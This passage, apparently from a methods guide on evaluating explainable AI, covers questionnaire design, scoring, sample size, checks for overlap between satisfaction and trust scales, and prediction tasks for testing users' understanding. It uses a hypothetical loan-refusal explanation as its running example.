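Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, gave 231 people one of four explanations of how a simulated self-driving car chooses its actions: a decision tree, one of two kinds of text, or a short program. They then used a survey about online services, replacing "e-service" with "explainable agent". This swap was more natural, but it made the trust items about the agent ("I trust this explainable agent") rather than the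 explanation. The format of the explanation had no significant effect on trust, which is not very surprising because the car followed the same rules in all four groups. The answers might have differed if the items had been about the explanation.

### When to ask

Users fill in the Curiosity Checklist when they ask for an explanation, and the satisfaction scale only after they have used the system. *Measures for explainable AI* mentions findings that people need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model of a system and begin to trust it. Ten cases is therefore a sensible rough minimum before they fill in the scale, when the explanation is about the system as a whole. If the explanation is a letter about one refusal, the applicant can answer as soon as he has read it.

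Trust takes longer to develop, so Hoffman and colleagues designed their separate trust scale for people with considerable experience of the system, and advise against using it straight after an explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay followed these instructions, which many researchers skip, and rejected the scale because their participants spent only about 20 minutes with the car. But their replacement survey also asked whether the agent was reliable and trustworthy, and participants still had only a one-minute video and four eight-second clips to judge from. It would have been safer to leave trust out or to call the answers first impressions.

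Some researchers want to know how ratings change as people learn. Hoffman's group recommend measuring trust repeatedly, with a few items after single cases or blocks of cases and the full scale partway through and at the end. The same plan would work for satisfaction. It also limits the burden on participants, which concerns the group. If a loan officer reviews 30 applications and fills in eight items after each, she gives 240 answers, and she will probably stop reading the questions long before she finishes. If she instead answers two items after every fifth application and the full eight-item scale at the end, she gives 20.

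Ratings from the same person are not independent. If 30 officers each rate ten explanations, an officer who rates one generously is likely to rate the others generously too. A test that treats the 300 ratings as independent can find differences that aren't there. The simplest remedy is to average each person's ratings first and compare the averages.

The order of tasks also matters. People often overestimate how well they understand a complex system, and having to spell out their understanding tends to correct this. A participant who rates an explanation before predicting the system's decisions may therefore give a higher rating than one who predicts first. Since satisfaction is a feeling, it is best to ask about it before any test. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, participants rated the explanations right after the explanation tasks, and only then the software as a whole, which is another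 good precaution.

### Who can answer

The right respondents are people who would use the explanation, or people much like them. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, excluded 18 papers whose participants had no relevant knowledge for the task, such as people without medical training who judged predictions of breast cancer. Such people can answer an item on whether the explanation is useful to their goals, but the answer means little if they have no goals related to the task.

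Knowledge of AI also seems to affect the ratings. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, ten novices rated the same explanations somewhat higher than ten experts did, although the difference could be chance (*p* = .08). The experts were more critical of the explanations' detail and completeness. If one group in an experiment has more experts, its explanation may be rated lower for that reason alone. Researchers can record experience and balance it across groups, but few seem to. Most of the healthcare studies in the review didn't report what their participants knew about AI.

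People who saw no explanation can't answer the items meaningfully, because the items begin "This explanation" and those words refer to nothing they saw. They will usually fill in the form anyway if researchers hand it out, as they did in Sunny's and Silva's studies.

Questionnaire ratings may reflect more than the explanation a system provides. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) studied chatbots that suggest what may be causing a person's symptoms. In the study, 750 healthy people watched a three-minute video of a chat that ended in a diagnosis of either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease that also causes head pain. Three groups got different explanations: the main symptoms behind the diagnosis, how many people with those symptoms had the disease, or which missing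 symptom would have changed the diagnosis. A fourth group got no explanation. Even in that group, people who saw the migraine diagnosis gave clearly higher ratings for comprehension than people who saw the temporal arteritis diagnosis (*p* = .002). Woodcock and colleagues suggest that people treated the chat itself as an explanation and compared the diagnosis with what they already knew.

Researchers can have everyone rate the system, or they can give the comparison group a simpler explanation to rate. In the German study, for instance, the control group rated the accuracy figures. This second approach keeps the satisfaction scale usable, but it shows only whether the new explanation is more satisfying than the simple one, not whether explaining anything was worthwhile.

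### Adapting the scale for lay users

Woodcock and colleagues also had to adapt the questionnaire itself. They considered existing trust scales unsuitable because these scales assume expert users who work with a system repeatedly, while most people open a symptom checker only when they feel ill. They started from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and wrote three questions in each of four categories: faith in the system, willingness to act on the explanation, satisfaction, and comprehension.

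Before the main study, the researchers tested the video and questions in *cognitive interviews* with 11 people aged 28 to 62, who talked through how they understood each question. They expected the chat to end like a visit to the doctor, with information about the disease and advice on what to do if the symptoms got worse, so the researchers added both. Otherwise, participants in the main study might have rated the explanation lower because the chat lacked information unrelated to the explanation. Such interviews can be done in a few days and are probably the most useful step in adapting a questionnaire.

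Answers to the adapted questionnaire formed two groups for temporal arteritis and three for migraine, instead of the four planned categories. A "faith" score was therefore not built in quite the same way for both diseases, and no other study's scores are comparable with either. Keeping the original eight items and adding the new questions after them would have made the form longer but preserved a comparison with other studies.

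### From answers to scores

Our loan officer answers the eight items with 4, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 2 and 3. Her total is 29 and her mean is 29 divided by 8, or 3.63. Both contain the same information, but the mean is easier to read because it stays on the five-point scale she used. It also makes mistakes easier to notice, such as the impossible average total of 42.75 in the 2018 paper. As a mean, that would have been 5.34, which is above the scale's maximum of 5.

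If she skips the seventh item, on accuracy, which she would have given a 2, her total drops to 27, as if she were less satisfied. The mean of the seven items she answered is 3.86, which is too high, because averaging in effect gives the missing item the mean of the others. This error is usually smaller than the error in the total, and it is tolerable if people skip few items. A reasonable rule is to score everyone who answered at least six of the eight items and leave out the rest. The team should set the rule before it sees the data and report how many people the rule affected.

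If many people skip the same item, it probably doesn't apply to them. Applicants may well skip the item on how to use the system, since they don't use it. The team should then report that item separately and not fill the gaps with 3s, because a 3 means a neutral opinion, not that the item doesn't apply.

Studies also lose whole participants. The German study collected 265 sets of answers and kept 196, after removing incomplete ones and people who failed attention checks, among others. These exclusions may be justified, but if the people who gave up were those the explanation confused, the remaining answers would overstate satisfaction. Reporting the exclusions for each group lets readers check for this. Woodcock and colleagues removed anyone who finished in under 210 seconds, a time that left less than 30 seconds for the questions after the video. A minimum time is especially useful for the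 satisfaction scale, which has no reverse-scored item.

In a hypothetical comparison, thirty applicants receive a new letter that names the reason for the refusal, and thirty receive the old alphabetical list of factors.

| | New letter | Old list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 30 |
| Mean item score | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The same mean as a total out of 40 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

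The difference is 0.4 points. Its standard error is 0.194, found by squaring each standard deviation, dividing by 30, adding the two results and taking the square root. Multiplying the standard error by 2.00, the t value for samples of this size, gives a margin of 0.39, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.79. The new letter is probably more satisfying, but the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of a point.

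Dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation of 0.75 gives Cohen's *d* of about 0.53, a medium effect by the usual conventions. Totals would give the same *d*, because the difference and the standard deviation would both be eight times as large.

The steps between "disagree somewhat" and "agree strongly" may not be equal, so some researchers prefer medians. *Explaining AI Without Code* reports a median of 4 or 5 for every item. Medians avoid the problem of unequal steps but are coarse, and both of our groups could easily have a median of 4 on a single item. It is better to report means along with a chart of how many people gave each answer, because a mean of 3.5 can come from a group that is mildly positive or from one split between delight and annoyance, and a developer would respond to these differently.

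### How many people

Was 30 per group enough? *Power* is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups and the conventional 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a *d* of 0.5, the formula gives 63, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation raises it to 64.

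This is because chance moves the observed effect around the true one. With 64 people per group, an observed *d* has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5, about four studies in five will reach significance. With 30 per group, the threshold is about 0.52, which is higher than the true effect, so slightly more than half of such studies will miss it. Those that reach it will mostly be studies in which chance raised the observed effect, and their observed effects will average around 0.7. The invented study, at 0.53, was barely significant. If the true effect is 0.5, a repeat should fail about as often as it succeeds.

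Halving *d* quadruples the number of people needed, and a *d* of 0.25 takes about 250 per group. The German study had 96 and 100 people, enough to detect a *d* of about 0.4, and it found a *d* of 0.165. It reports this as no difference in satisfaction, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.29 points, so a modest difference remains possible. Sunny states that 15 participants met the requirements for detecting medium effects at a stricter significance level of 1%. Detecting a medium effect between just two groups at that level would take about 95 people in each.

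Small samples are common. The studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed had 34.5 users on average, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Two groups of eight can reliably detect only a *d* of about 1.5 or more, roughly the difference between a careful explanation and a deliberately bad one. Doctors are hard to recruit, and a study needs fewer people if everyone rates both explanations, but only six of those 21 small studies acknowledged their sample size as a limitation.

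A team should also allow for losses. If it loses a quarter of its participants, as the German study did, it has to recruit about 87 people per group to end up with 64.

### No score is satisfactory by itself

Whether the new letter's score of 3.9 is good depends on a threshold, which the scale doesn't provide. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a *measure* from a *metric*. A measure is a scale with a procedure for placing people or systems on it. A metric, in their sense, is a threshold on that scale that someone uses to make a decision, and they write that "Metrics come from policy." Most people use the two words interchangeably, and the title of their own 2018 paper, which is about measures, includes "metrics". In their example, a surgeon who succeeds in less than 90% of carpal tunnel operations might be in trouble, while one who succeeds in 90% of spinal operations would be exceptional.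 The measure is the same in both cases, but the threshold depends on what is at stake and what others achieve.

An explanation can score above the scale's neutral label, 3, and still be unsatisfactory, because people tend to be polite about explanations. Even the deliberately poor chatbot conversations in the XEQ study scored slightly above neutral. A statistically significant difference shows that the new letter is probably better than the old list, but both may still be too poor to send.

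The lender therefore has to choose a threshold and justify it, and the mean score may not be the best measure to set it on. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 10% of people who receive the new letter will average below 3, compared with about 27% for the old list. With 1,000 refusals a month, that is about 100 unhappy readers instead of 270. A manager can weigh those numbers against the cost of phone calls and complaints, which she can't do with a difference of 0.4 points.

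She might decide that no more than 15% of refused applicants may score below 3, and set a looser limit for an internal tool whose users can ask the developers in person. Other lenders could reasonably choose different limits. She should choose hers before the results arrive, since people who choose afterwards tend to pick a limit that their results just meet. She should also check who the remaining 10% are. If most of them were refused by mistake, the letter may not be helping the applicants who need it most.

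## Checking that a scale measures satisfaction and not general approval

Even if the new letter meets the manager's limit, she can't be sure what the applicants approved of. An applicant who likes the lender's friendly website may agree that the letter is satisfying, that he understands the system and that he trusts it, without thinking about any of these separately. All three scores would then reflect the same general opinion, and a high alpha can't rule this out.

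### Liking everything and agreeing with everything

In a *halo effect*, a person's general impression of something affects their judgments of its particular qualities. Some people also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call *acquiescence*. If acquiescence accounted for a third of the variation in both satisfaction and trust scores, the two would correlate at 0.33 even if people's actual satisfaction and trust were unrelated.

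Reverse-worded items can expose a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of what they say. For example, a loan officer contradicts herself if she agrees both that an explanation has enough detail and that it leaves out details she needs. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale no longer has any reverse-worded items.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a questionnaire on how reliable people find large language models, pairs a positive item with a negative one for each of five qualities. After the researchers reversed the scores on the negative items, the items in each pair correlated at 0.65 to 0.79. If people had agreed with everything, those correlations would have been negative.

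Pairs like these don't detect halo effects, however, because an officer who loves the system will reject the complaint about missing details as readily as she accepts the praise. A researcher has to compare her answers on the satisfaction and trust scales to find out whether she tells the two apart.

### Three checks for overlap

The first check is a confirmatory factor analysis with one factor for satisfaction and one for trust, which estimates the correlation between the two. This *latent correlation* is usually stronger than the correlation between the scores, because random error in the answers weakens the correlation between scores. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, for instance, the trust and distrust halves of a trust questionnaire correlated at −0.6, and their alphas were only 0.73 and 0.68. Dividing −0.6 by the square root of the product of the alphas gives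 a correlation of about −0.85 between the underlying opinions.

To apply the *Fornell–Larcker criterion*, the researcher squares each item's standardised loading and averages the squares for each factor. The result is the average variance extracted (AVE), the share of the items' variation that their factor explains. Two factors pass if the correlation between them is lower than the square root of each factor's AVE.

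The *heterotrait–monotrait ratio* (HTMT) needs only the correlations between items:

HTMT = mean correlation between items from different scales / √(mean correlation within the first scale × mean correlation within the second)

A ratio near 1 means that satisfaction items correlate with trust items about as strongly as with each other. Researchers usually set the limit at 0.85 or 0.90.

If two satisfaction items each load at 0.8 and two trust items each load at 0.7, the satisfaction items correlate at 0.64 and the trust items at 0.49. The denominator of the HTMT is the geometric mean of these two correlations, 0.56. The square roots of the AVEs are 0.8 and 0.7, so the latent correlation between satisfaction and trust must be below 0.7 to meet the Fornell–Larcker criterion. Because the loadings are equal within each scale, the HTMT equals this latent correlation.

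| Mean correlation between a satisfaction item and a trust item | Latent correlation and HTMT | Fornell–Larcker, limit 0.70 | HTMT, limit 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.50 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.42 | 0.75 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | Fail | Fail |

The checks can disagree, as in the middle row, because weak items lower the Fornell–Larcker limit but not the HTMT limit. Neither limit sharply separates distinct constructs from overlapping ones. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reports an HTMT of 0.82 between trust and privacy, just below the limit, and sensibly treats the two as only partly distinct.

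People can rate related qualities separately. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants rated an AI assistant on six qualities, including ability, benevolence and integrity. All fifteen pairs of qualities passed both checks. The closest pair, ability and integrity, had a latent correlation of 0.67 against a Fornell–Larcker limit of 0.85. But passing shows only that people answered two sets of items differently, possibly for a trivial reason such as negative wording in one set.

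### Fake reviews: five qualities, one preference

The clearest failure so far comes from *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, where satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99. The researchers showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews, some of them fake. Each review came with two explanations of why an AI had classified it as real or fake. One was a short written list of reasons, such as the reviewer claiming to have bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. The other highlighted words in the review. Participants compared the two explanations on 13 items covering six qualities, using a scale that ran from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, which gave 996 sets of ratings.

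The items for each quality were consistent with one another, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88. But satisfaction, understandability, trust, decision support and persuasiveness were nearly interchangeable. All ten pairs failed the Fornell–Larcker criterion and had an HTMT above 0.85, and seven were above 0.90. For satisfaction and understandability, the Fornell–Larcker limit was 0.84. Given their alphas, the ordinary correlation between the two scores would be about 0.86, so a researcher who looked only at that might have thought they still differed somewhat.

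The study mentions halo effects as a likely explanation but keeps the qualities separate for two reasons. The first is that the items for each quality were consistent with each other, but they would be just as consistent if all of them measured general preference. The second is that earlier research treats the qualities as conceptually distinct and useful for design, which is a good reason to keep asking about them but not to report them as separate results.

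The study rightly calls its ranking of the qualities provisional, since the written reasons won by nearly the same margin on satisfaction (1.33) and understandability (1.31), on a scale from −2 to 2. But it also treats the win on each quality as independent support for its main finding. If the five favourable qualities reflect one preference, the five wins are closer to one result counted five times. The preference itself was strong, and this possible overlap doesn't cast doubt on it.

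The sixth quality, mental effort, had lower correlations, from 0.21 to 0.35. People may distinguish effort from approval, but the effort items were also the only ones on which a high rating was bad, and their answer labels were confusing. Someone who found the highlighted words more demanding had to choose the end of the scale labelled "much better" for highlighting. If even a few people chose the other end, the correlations would have dropped.

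The study's design probably increased the overlap. Most participants preferred the written reasons, so their ratings differed largely in how strongly they expressed that preference, and someone who tends to choose extreme answers will do so for every quality. The AI also classified all six reviews correctly, so no participant saw a clear explanation of a wrong verdict, which might have separated ratings of understanding from ratings of trust.

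### Counterfactual explanations: seven qualities, three factors

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change, such as a shorter loan term, that would have led to a different outcome. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analyses ratings of 30 such explanations, some altered to cover a wide range of quality. In one, a divorced 31-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week learns that she would earn an above-average salary with a bachelor's degree. After exclusions, 196 people had each rated all 30 explanations on overall satisfaction and seven qualities, using one item for each. This gave 5,880 sets of ratings.

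An exploratory factor analysis of the seven qualities gave three factors that together explained 66% of the variation.

| Quality | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Feasibility | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Fairness | 0.69 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Completeness | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Understandability | 0.37 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
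| Complexity | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.38 |

Describing the results as "three factors" may overstate the structure in the table. Five of the seven qualities belong mainly to the first factor, and the second is almost entirely understandability. The third is weak, and all three together explain only about 15% of the variation in complexity. Domnich and colleagues conclude that people form an integrated sense of whether an explanation is good.

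The seven qualities explained 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and about 72% for explanations not used to fit the model. Random error, which any single rating contains, may account for most of the rest. When the other ratings stayed the same, an extra point of trust or feasibility was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction (on six-point scales), compared with 0.17 for completeness.

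Without trust and feasibility, the other five qualities still explained 58% of the variance in satisfaction. Domnich and colleagues take this to mean that those qualities matter too. They may be right, but a halo effect would produce the same result, because every rating would partly reflect general approval of the explanation. When trust and feasibility were removed from the model, the coefficient for completeness rose from 0.17 to 0.41 and that for consistency from 0.07 to 0.32. The coefficients are therefore not a forecast of how much satisfaction will rise if a developer improves one quality.

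The two studies used very different items for understandability, which helps explain why it was almost the same as satisfaction in one and had its own factor in the other. The fake-review study used three broad items about whether an explanation was easier to understand, clearer, and better at making the AI's decision-making transparent. Domnich and colleagues had people rate only whether they understood the *phrasing*, mainly to identify participants with poor English. Our applicant would understand every word of "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" and find it useless. A wide range of explanations also gave people more chances to rate one quality high and another low.

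The two studies agree on the larger question of whether satisfaction can be distinguished from general approval, because most of the favourable judgments were correlated in both. Domnich and colleagues left satisfaction out of their factor analysis, so their three factors can't show whether it is separate from the other judgments.

### How much of satisfaction is trust?

Users can agree with the satisfaction scale's item on when to trust the system without trusting the system. If an explanation reveals a serious weakness, they should agree with the item and trust the system less. A team can check whether users understand the item this way by showing them explanations that reveal a bad system. If agreement with the item falls along with trust, users are probably reading the item as "I trust the system".

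Hoffman and colleagues also published a separate XAI Trust Scale in 2018, with eight items in the same five-step format.

| Item, shortened | Source | What else could affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| I am confident in it and feel that it works well | Cahour and Forzy | General approval |
| Its outputs are very predictable | Cahour and Forzy | Understanding of the system |
| It is very reliable, and I can count on it to be correct all the time | Cahour and Forzy | How literally people take "all the time" |
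| I feel safe that I will get the right answers | Cahour and Forzy | What is at stake |
| It is efficient because it works very quickly | Cahour and Forzy | Speed |
| I am wary of it (reverse-scored) | Jian and colleagues, 2000 | A cautious temperament |
| It can do the task better than a novice | Schaefer, 2013 | Opinion of novices |
| I like using it for decision making | Madsen and Gregor, 2000 | Liking |

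The last item almost directly measures general approval. Predictability overlaps with understanding, and the group knew that such concepts overlap. In their review of older trust scales, they write that Madsen and Gregor's scale is as much about the user's mental model as about trust, and that some of Schaefer's items on communication are redundant with explanation satisfaction.

The researchers did not test the new scale. They inferred that it was reliable because its items resemble those of two reliable scales, and they assumed its content validity for similar reasons. The two versions of Schrills and colleagues' scale showed that such resemblance is weak evidence.

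Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, have since tested the XAI Trust Scale properly. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, in which one system worked well and the other failed. The failing car apparently didn't slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A single factor fitted the scale well (comparative fit index 0.986), so adding up its items is defensible. However, the analysis pooled ratings of flawless systems with ratings of very bad ones, and such a large difference will move nearly every item in the same direction. The study also didn't measure explanation satisfaction, so it can't show whether the trust and satisfaction scales overlap.

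Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire, the one researchers use most often with AI, did worse. A single-factor model fit poorly (0.887), and the items formed two groups, trust and distrust, that correlated at −0.70. All the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively, so the split may come from the wording. *Distrust in (X)AI: Measurement Artifact or Distinct Construct?* (2023) raises this question.

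Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and distrust are distinct, partly because they relate differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings at 0.46 with distrust but −0.32 with trust. This is decent evidence, but a habit of giving high ratings would produce a similar pattern, because it raises every correlation, making the positive ones stronger and the negative ones weaker. The correlation of 0.41 also suggests that trust ratings reflect more than a good mood.

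The questionnaire in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) separates some of the attitudes that the XAI Trust Scale combines into one score. Emotional trust and trust in the system's competence had an HTMT of about 0.6, well within the limits. A single total can hide the difference between an officer who likes the system and one who thinks it is accurate.

### Different concepts, similar ratings

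Defenders of separate scales can rightly reply that concepts may differ even if their ratings always move together. If a carpenter measures only square tables, length and width correlate perfectly, though they are different things. He needs an oblong table to show that he can measure them separately. Similarly, too many explanation studies compare two explanations where one is better in every way, so they can't show whether the scales measure different things.

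The reply justifies keeping two concepts, but a team that reports a result for each also needs evidence that its participants could tell the concepts apart. The team can get that evidence by varying the explanations and the system separately. For example, loan officers could see either a good or a poor record of the system's performance on past loans, and receive either clear or vague explanations.

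| Explanations and system | Satisfaction, if distinct | Trust, if distinct | Both ratings, if people report only general approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, accurate | High | High | High |
| Clear, inaccurate | High | Low | Middling |
| Vague, accurate | Low | High | Middling |
| Vague, inaccurate | Low | Low | Low |

A study with only the first and last rows can't show whether a scale measures satisfaction or general approval. Even with all four rows, clarity may legitimately affect trust ratings too, because a clear explanation can be a good reason for trust. A large difference in effects is better evidence that the scale measures satisfaction: clarity should affect satisfaction much more than trust, and accuracy should affect trust much more than satisfaction.

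Satisfaction and self-reported understanding are harder to separate, since satisfaction is by definition a feeling of *sufficient* understanding. The team could vary what people need by giving the same rough explanation to applicants who only have to check that the lender used the right income and to applicants who have to plan a new application. Both groups should report about the same understanding, but the second group should be less satisfied. If the two ratings still vary together, people are probably ignoring the word "sufficient".

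An easy check is to add an item about something the explanation can't affect, such as the politeness of the lender's phone staff. If the new letter raises that rating too, at least part of its effect on the ratings comes from general approval (a halo effect).

The factor analysis needs many people. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least ten, and ideally twenty, observations for each number the model estimates. A two-factor model of the eight satisfaction items and the eight trust items estimates 33 numbers (16 loadings, 16 error variances and one correlation), so it needs 330 to 660 people. A smaller study can't establish whether the two scales measure different things, so its researchers should choose one rating as their main result in advance and not count similar gains on the others as further confirmation.

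## Testing what users understand

A good satisfaction scale can show that the applicant feels he understands the refusal, but not that he actually understands it. To test that, a researcher has to give him a task. Hoffman and colleagues list eleven tasks that can reveal a user's mental model. The table covers those best suited to explanation studies, with a separate row for what-if questions.

| Task | What the user does | What the researcher counts | Main strength | Main weakness |
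|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Says what the system will output for a new case | Matches with the real outputs | Quick, with a clear answer key | Guessing can produce a good score |
| What-if question | Says how a change would affect the output, or finds a change that alters it | Matches with the real outputs | Exposes wrong beliefs that fit ordinary cases | Some changes produce unrealistic cases |
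| Teach-back | Explains the system in her own words | Right, missing and wrong statements | Reveals beliefs that nobody thought to ask about | Slow to code, and some people know more than they can say |
| Finding planted errors | Marks what is wrong in a flawed explanation | Errors found and false alarms | Can bring misconceptions to light | Someone has to write believable errors |
| Diagram | Draws the parts of the system and their links | Right, missing and wrong links | Shows how the parts fit together | Takes time, and rarely shows how much each part matters |
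| ShadowBox | Criticises an explanation, then sees an expert's criticism | Points shared with the expert | Quick, and users learn from it | Covers only what the explanation mentions |

### Predicting the system's output

Researchers call the basic prediction task *forward simulation*. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran it in four steps, with students who predicted, for example, whether a model would put someone's income above $50,000. The students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They went back to the 16 cases, now with explanations, and finally predicted the new cases again. The gain between the two rounds of predictions estimates how much the explanations helped. (Some of the gain may come from practice, so it is worth adding a group that gets the second look without explanations.)

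The test cases must differ from the explained cases, because many explanations give the answer away. If users read in a letter that the forty-year term led to a refusal, they can "predict" the refusal without understanding the system.

Guessing is harder to deal with. Suppose the lender's system answers "yes" to 80% of applications, and two loan officers predict its answers to 100 typical applications. One officer says "yes" every time, while the other has learned something about the system.

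| | Always says "yes" | Has learned something |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals predicted correctly | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Refusals predicted correctly | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Raw accuracy | 80% | 86% |
| Expected accuracy with 50 approvals and 50 refusals | 50% | 80% |
| Chance-corrected score (Cohen's kappa) | 0 | 0.58 |

Raw accuracy puts the officers only six points apart, although the first understands nothing. With equal numbers of approvals and refusals, the gap grows to 30 points. If the team already has unbalanced data, it can correct the score instead:

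kappa = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

The second officer said "yes" 78 times, so her expected score by chance is 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22, or about 0.67. She scored 0.86, which makes her kappa 0.58. The first officer's expected score by chance is 0.80, the same as her actual score, so her kappa is 0.

Balancing the cases is usually better, because 20 refusals are not many to judge anyone by. But an officer who has learned that the system approves most people will say "yes" too often on a balanced test, so the researcher should tell her about the mix or balance the training cases as well. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people 20 training cases with feedback and 20 test cases without, and split both sets evenly between two classes. On such a test, someone has to get 15 of 20 right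 before luck is an unlikely explanation (people who guess do this about 2% of the time). On a ten-case test they need nine, so very short tests can identify only people who are nearly perfect.

A user can also score well on a prediction test by knowing about loans and nothing about the system. If the system is right 90% of the time, a loan officer who always knows which borrowers will repay can predict 90% of its outputs by giving the true answer. Hase and Bansal prevented this by balancing cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, which would lower that officer's score to 50%. However, the score then no longer estimates how well people would predict the system in daily use, where it is wrong less often.

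What-if questions, or *counterfactual simulation*, come in two forms. Hase and Bansal changed a case and had people predict the new output. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people had to find a change that would alter the output, which is harder to get right by guessing. Several changes may work, so the researcher has to run each proposed change through the system.

These questions are most useful when two causes usually occur together. Suppose large loans mostly have long terms, and an officer believes the system refuses large loans when it actually refuses long terms. She will predict most cases correctly. A question about a large loan with a short term would reveal her mistake, because she would predict a refusal and the system would approve the loan.

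Some recent studies use language models in place of human participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had language models answer what-if questions about other models' behaviour, and had people answer a subset as a check. This method is cheap, but it mainly shows whether an explanation contains the necessary information, which a loan applicant may still be unable to use.

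### Testing people after a conversation

Explanations from a chatbot are harder to test because each user sees different ones. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested everyone on the same ten individuals before and after the explanations. Participants first judged from their own knowledge whether each individual earned over $50,000. They then studied ten teaching cases with explanations of a model's predictions. One group read a fixed report, and the other chose questions for a chatbot, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one changed. After each teaching case, everyone predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version. At the end, they predicted its outputs for the original ten individuals.

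The groups began about equal, and the chatbot group did better on the final test (*p* = .004). Judging from the test statistic, a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen report reader about 65% of the time. Within the chatbot group, people who asked more questions about specific attributes tended to predict better (a correlation of 0.51), though this may be because more motivated or capable people asked more of these questions.

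The first test used people's true incomes as its answer key and the last test used the model's outputs, so the difference between a person's two scores does not measure how much their understanding improved. The first test is still a good check that the groups were comparable.

The exclusions are more worrying, because the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. The researchers had added a random attribute, "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always presented as the least important. They removed people who used it to justify their final predictions, reasoning that they hadn't paid attention. Some may have paid attention but misunderstood the explanations, and removing them would make the explanations look more effective than they were.

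Mindlin and colleagues also adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the cases, using *item response theory*. In their version, each person has an ability *θ*, each case has a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))). If everyone answers the same cases, this ranks people exactly as a count of right answers would, so the adjustment is most helpful when people answer different cases.

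### Giving credit for near misses

Scoring users' predictions as right or wrong works for a system with two possible outputs, but not for one with many. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, had 86 people predict an AI's moves in an enlarged game of noughts and crosses with 36 squares. Ten people got the first prediction right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, a researcher can't tell whether one explanation works better than another.

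Their remedy is to use the AI's own estimates of how good each move is:

Loss in Value = value of the move the AI chose − value of the move the user predicted

In this game, a move's value is the AI's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing, in percentage points. If four squares are open, with values of 40, 35, 30 and −10, the AI takes the square worth 40. Someone who predicted the square worth 35 loses 5 points, and someone who predicted the square worth −10 loses 50. The old method would mark both predictions as wrong, with no difference between them. A simpler variant, Loss in Rank, measures how many places down the AI's ranking the predicted move was.

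Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, used the measure to compare two versions of a game-playing AI's explanations, with 69 participants and 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions on one prediction, and Loss in Value showed a difference on six. The researchers judged these differences by eye from plots, and with 17 comparisons a few could be chance. But the participants' comments suggested a cause that a developer can act on. The new version listed the AI's top five options for its previous move. On three of the six predictions, the latest move had not changed the course of the game, and the list was a good guide to the next move. On the other three, it had, and people who had seen the list were more likely to pick an outdated option.

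Partial credit doesn't make up for badly chosen test cases. When Koujalgi and colleagues regraded participants' predictions by rank, nearly everyone went from failing the second and third cases to doing well on them, and only the first case could distinguish between the groups.

A small loss can also be weak evidence of understanding if the values are close together. In the example above, random guesses would lose 16.25 points on average, so a loss of 5 is fairly good. If the four values were 40, 39, 38 and 37, random guesses would lose only 1.5 points on average. A study should therefore report the average loss from random guessing alongside the users' average loss.

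The measure also needs a system that assigns a value to every option. A lender's system that scores applications could supply these values, but a wrong prediction about a borderline case would carry almost no penalty. That is reasonable for measuring an officer's understanding, but it doesn't reflect the effect of refusal on an applicant who narrowly missed approval.

### Explaining the system back

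In a teach-back task, the user explains the system in her own words. Researchers can score the answer with a rubric, as Hamid and colleagues did alongside their predictions, or break it into *propositions*, short statements of how concepts are related.

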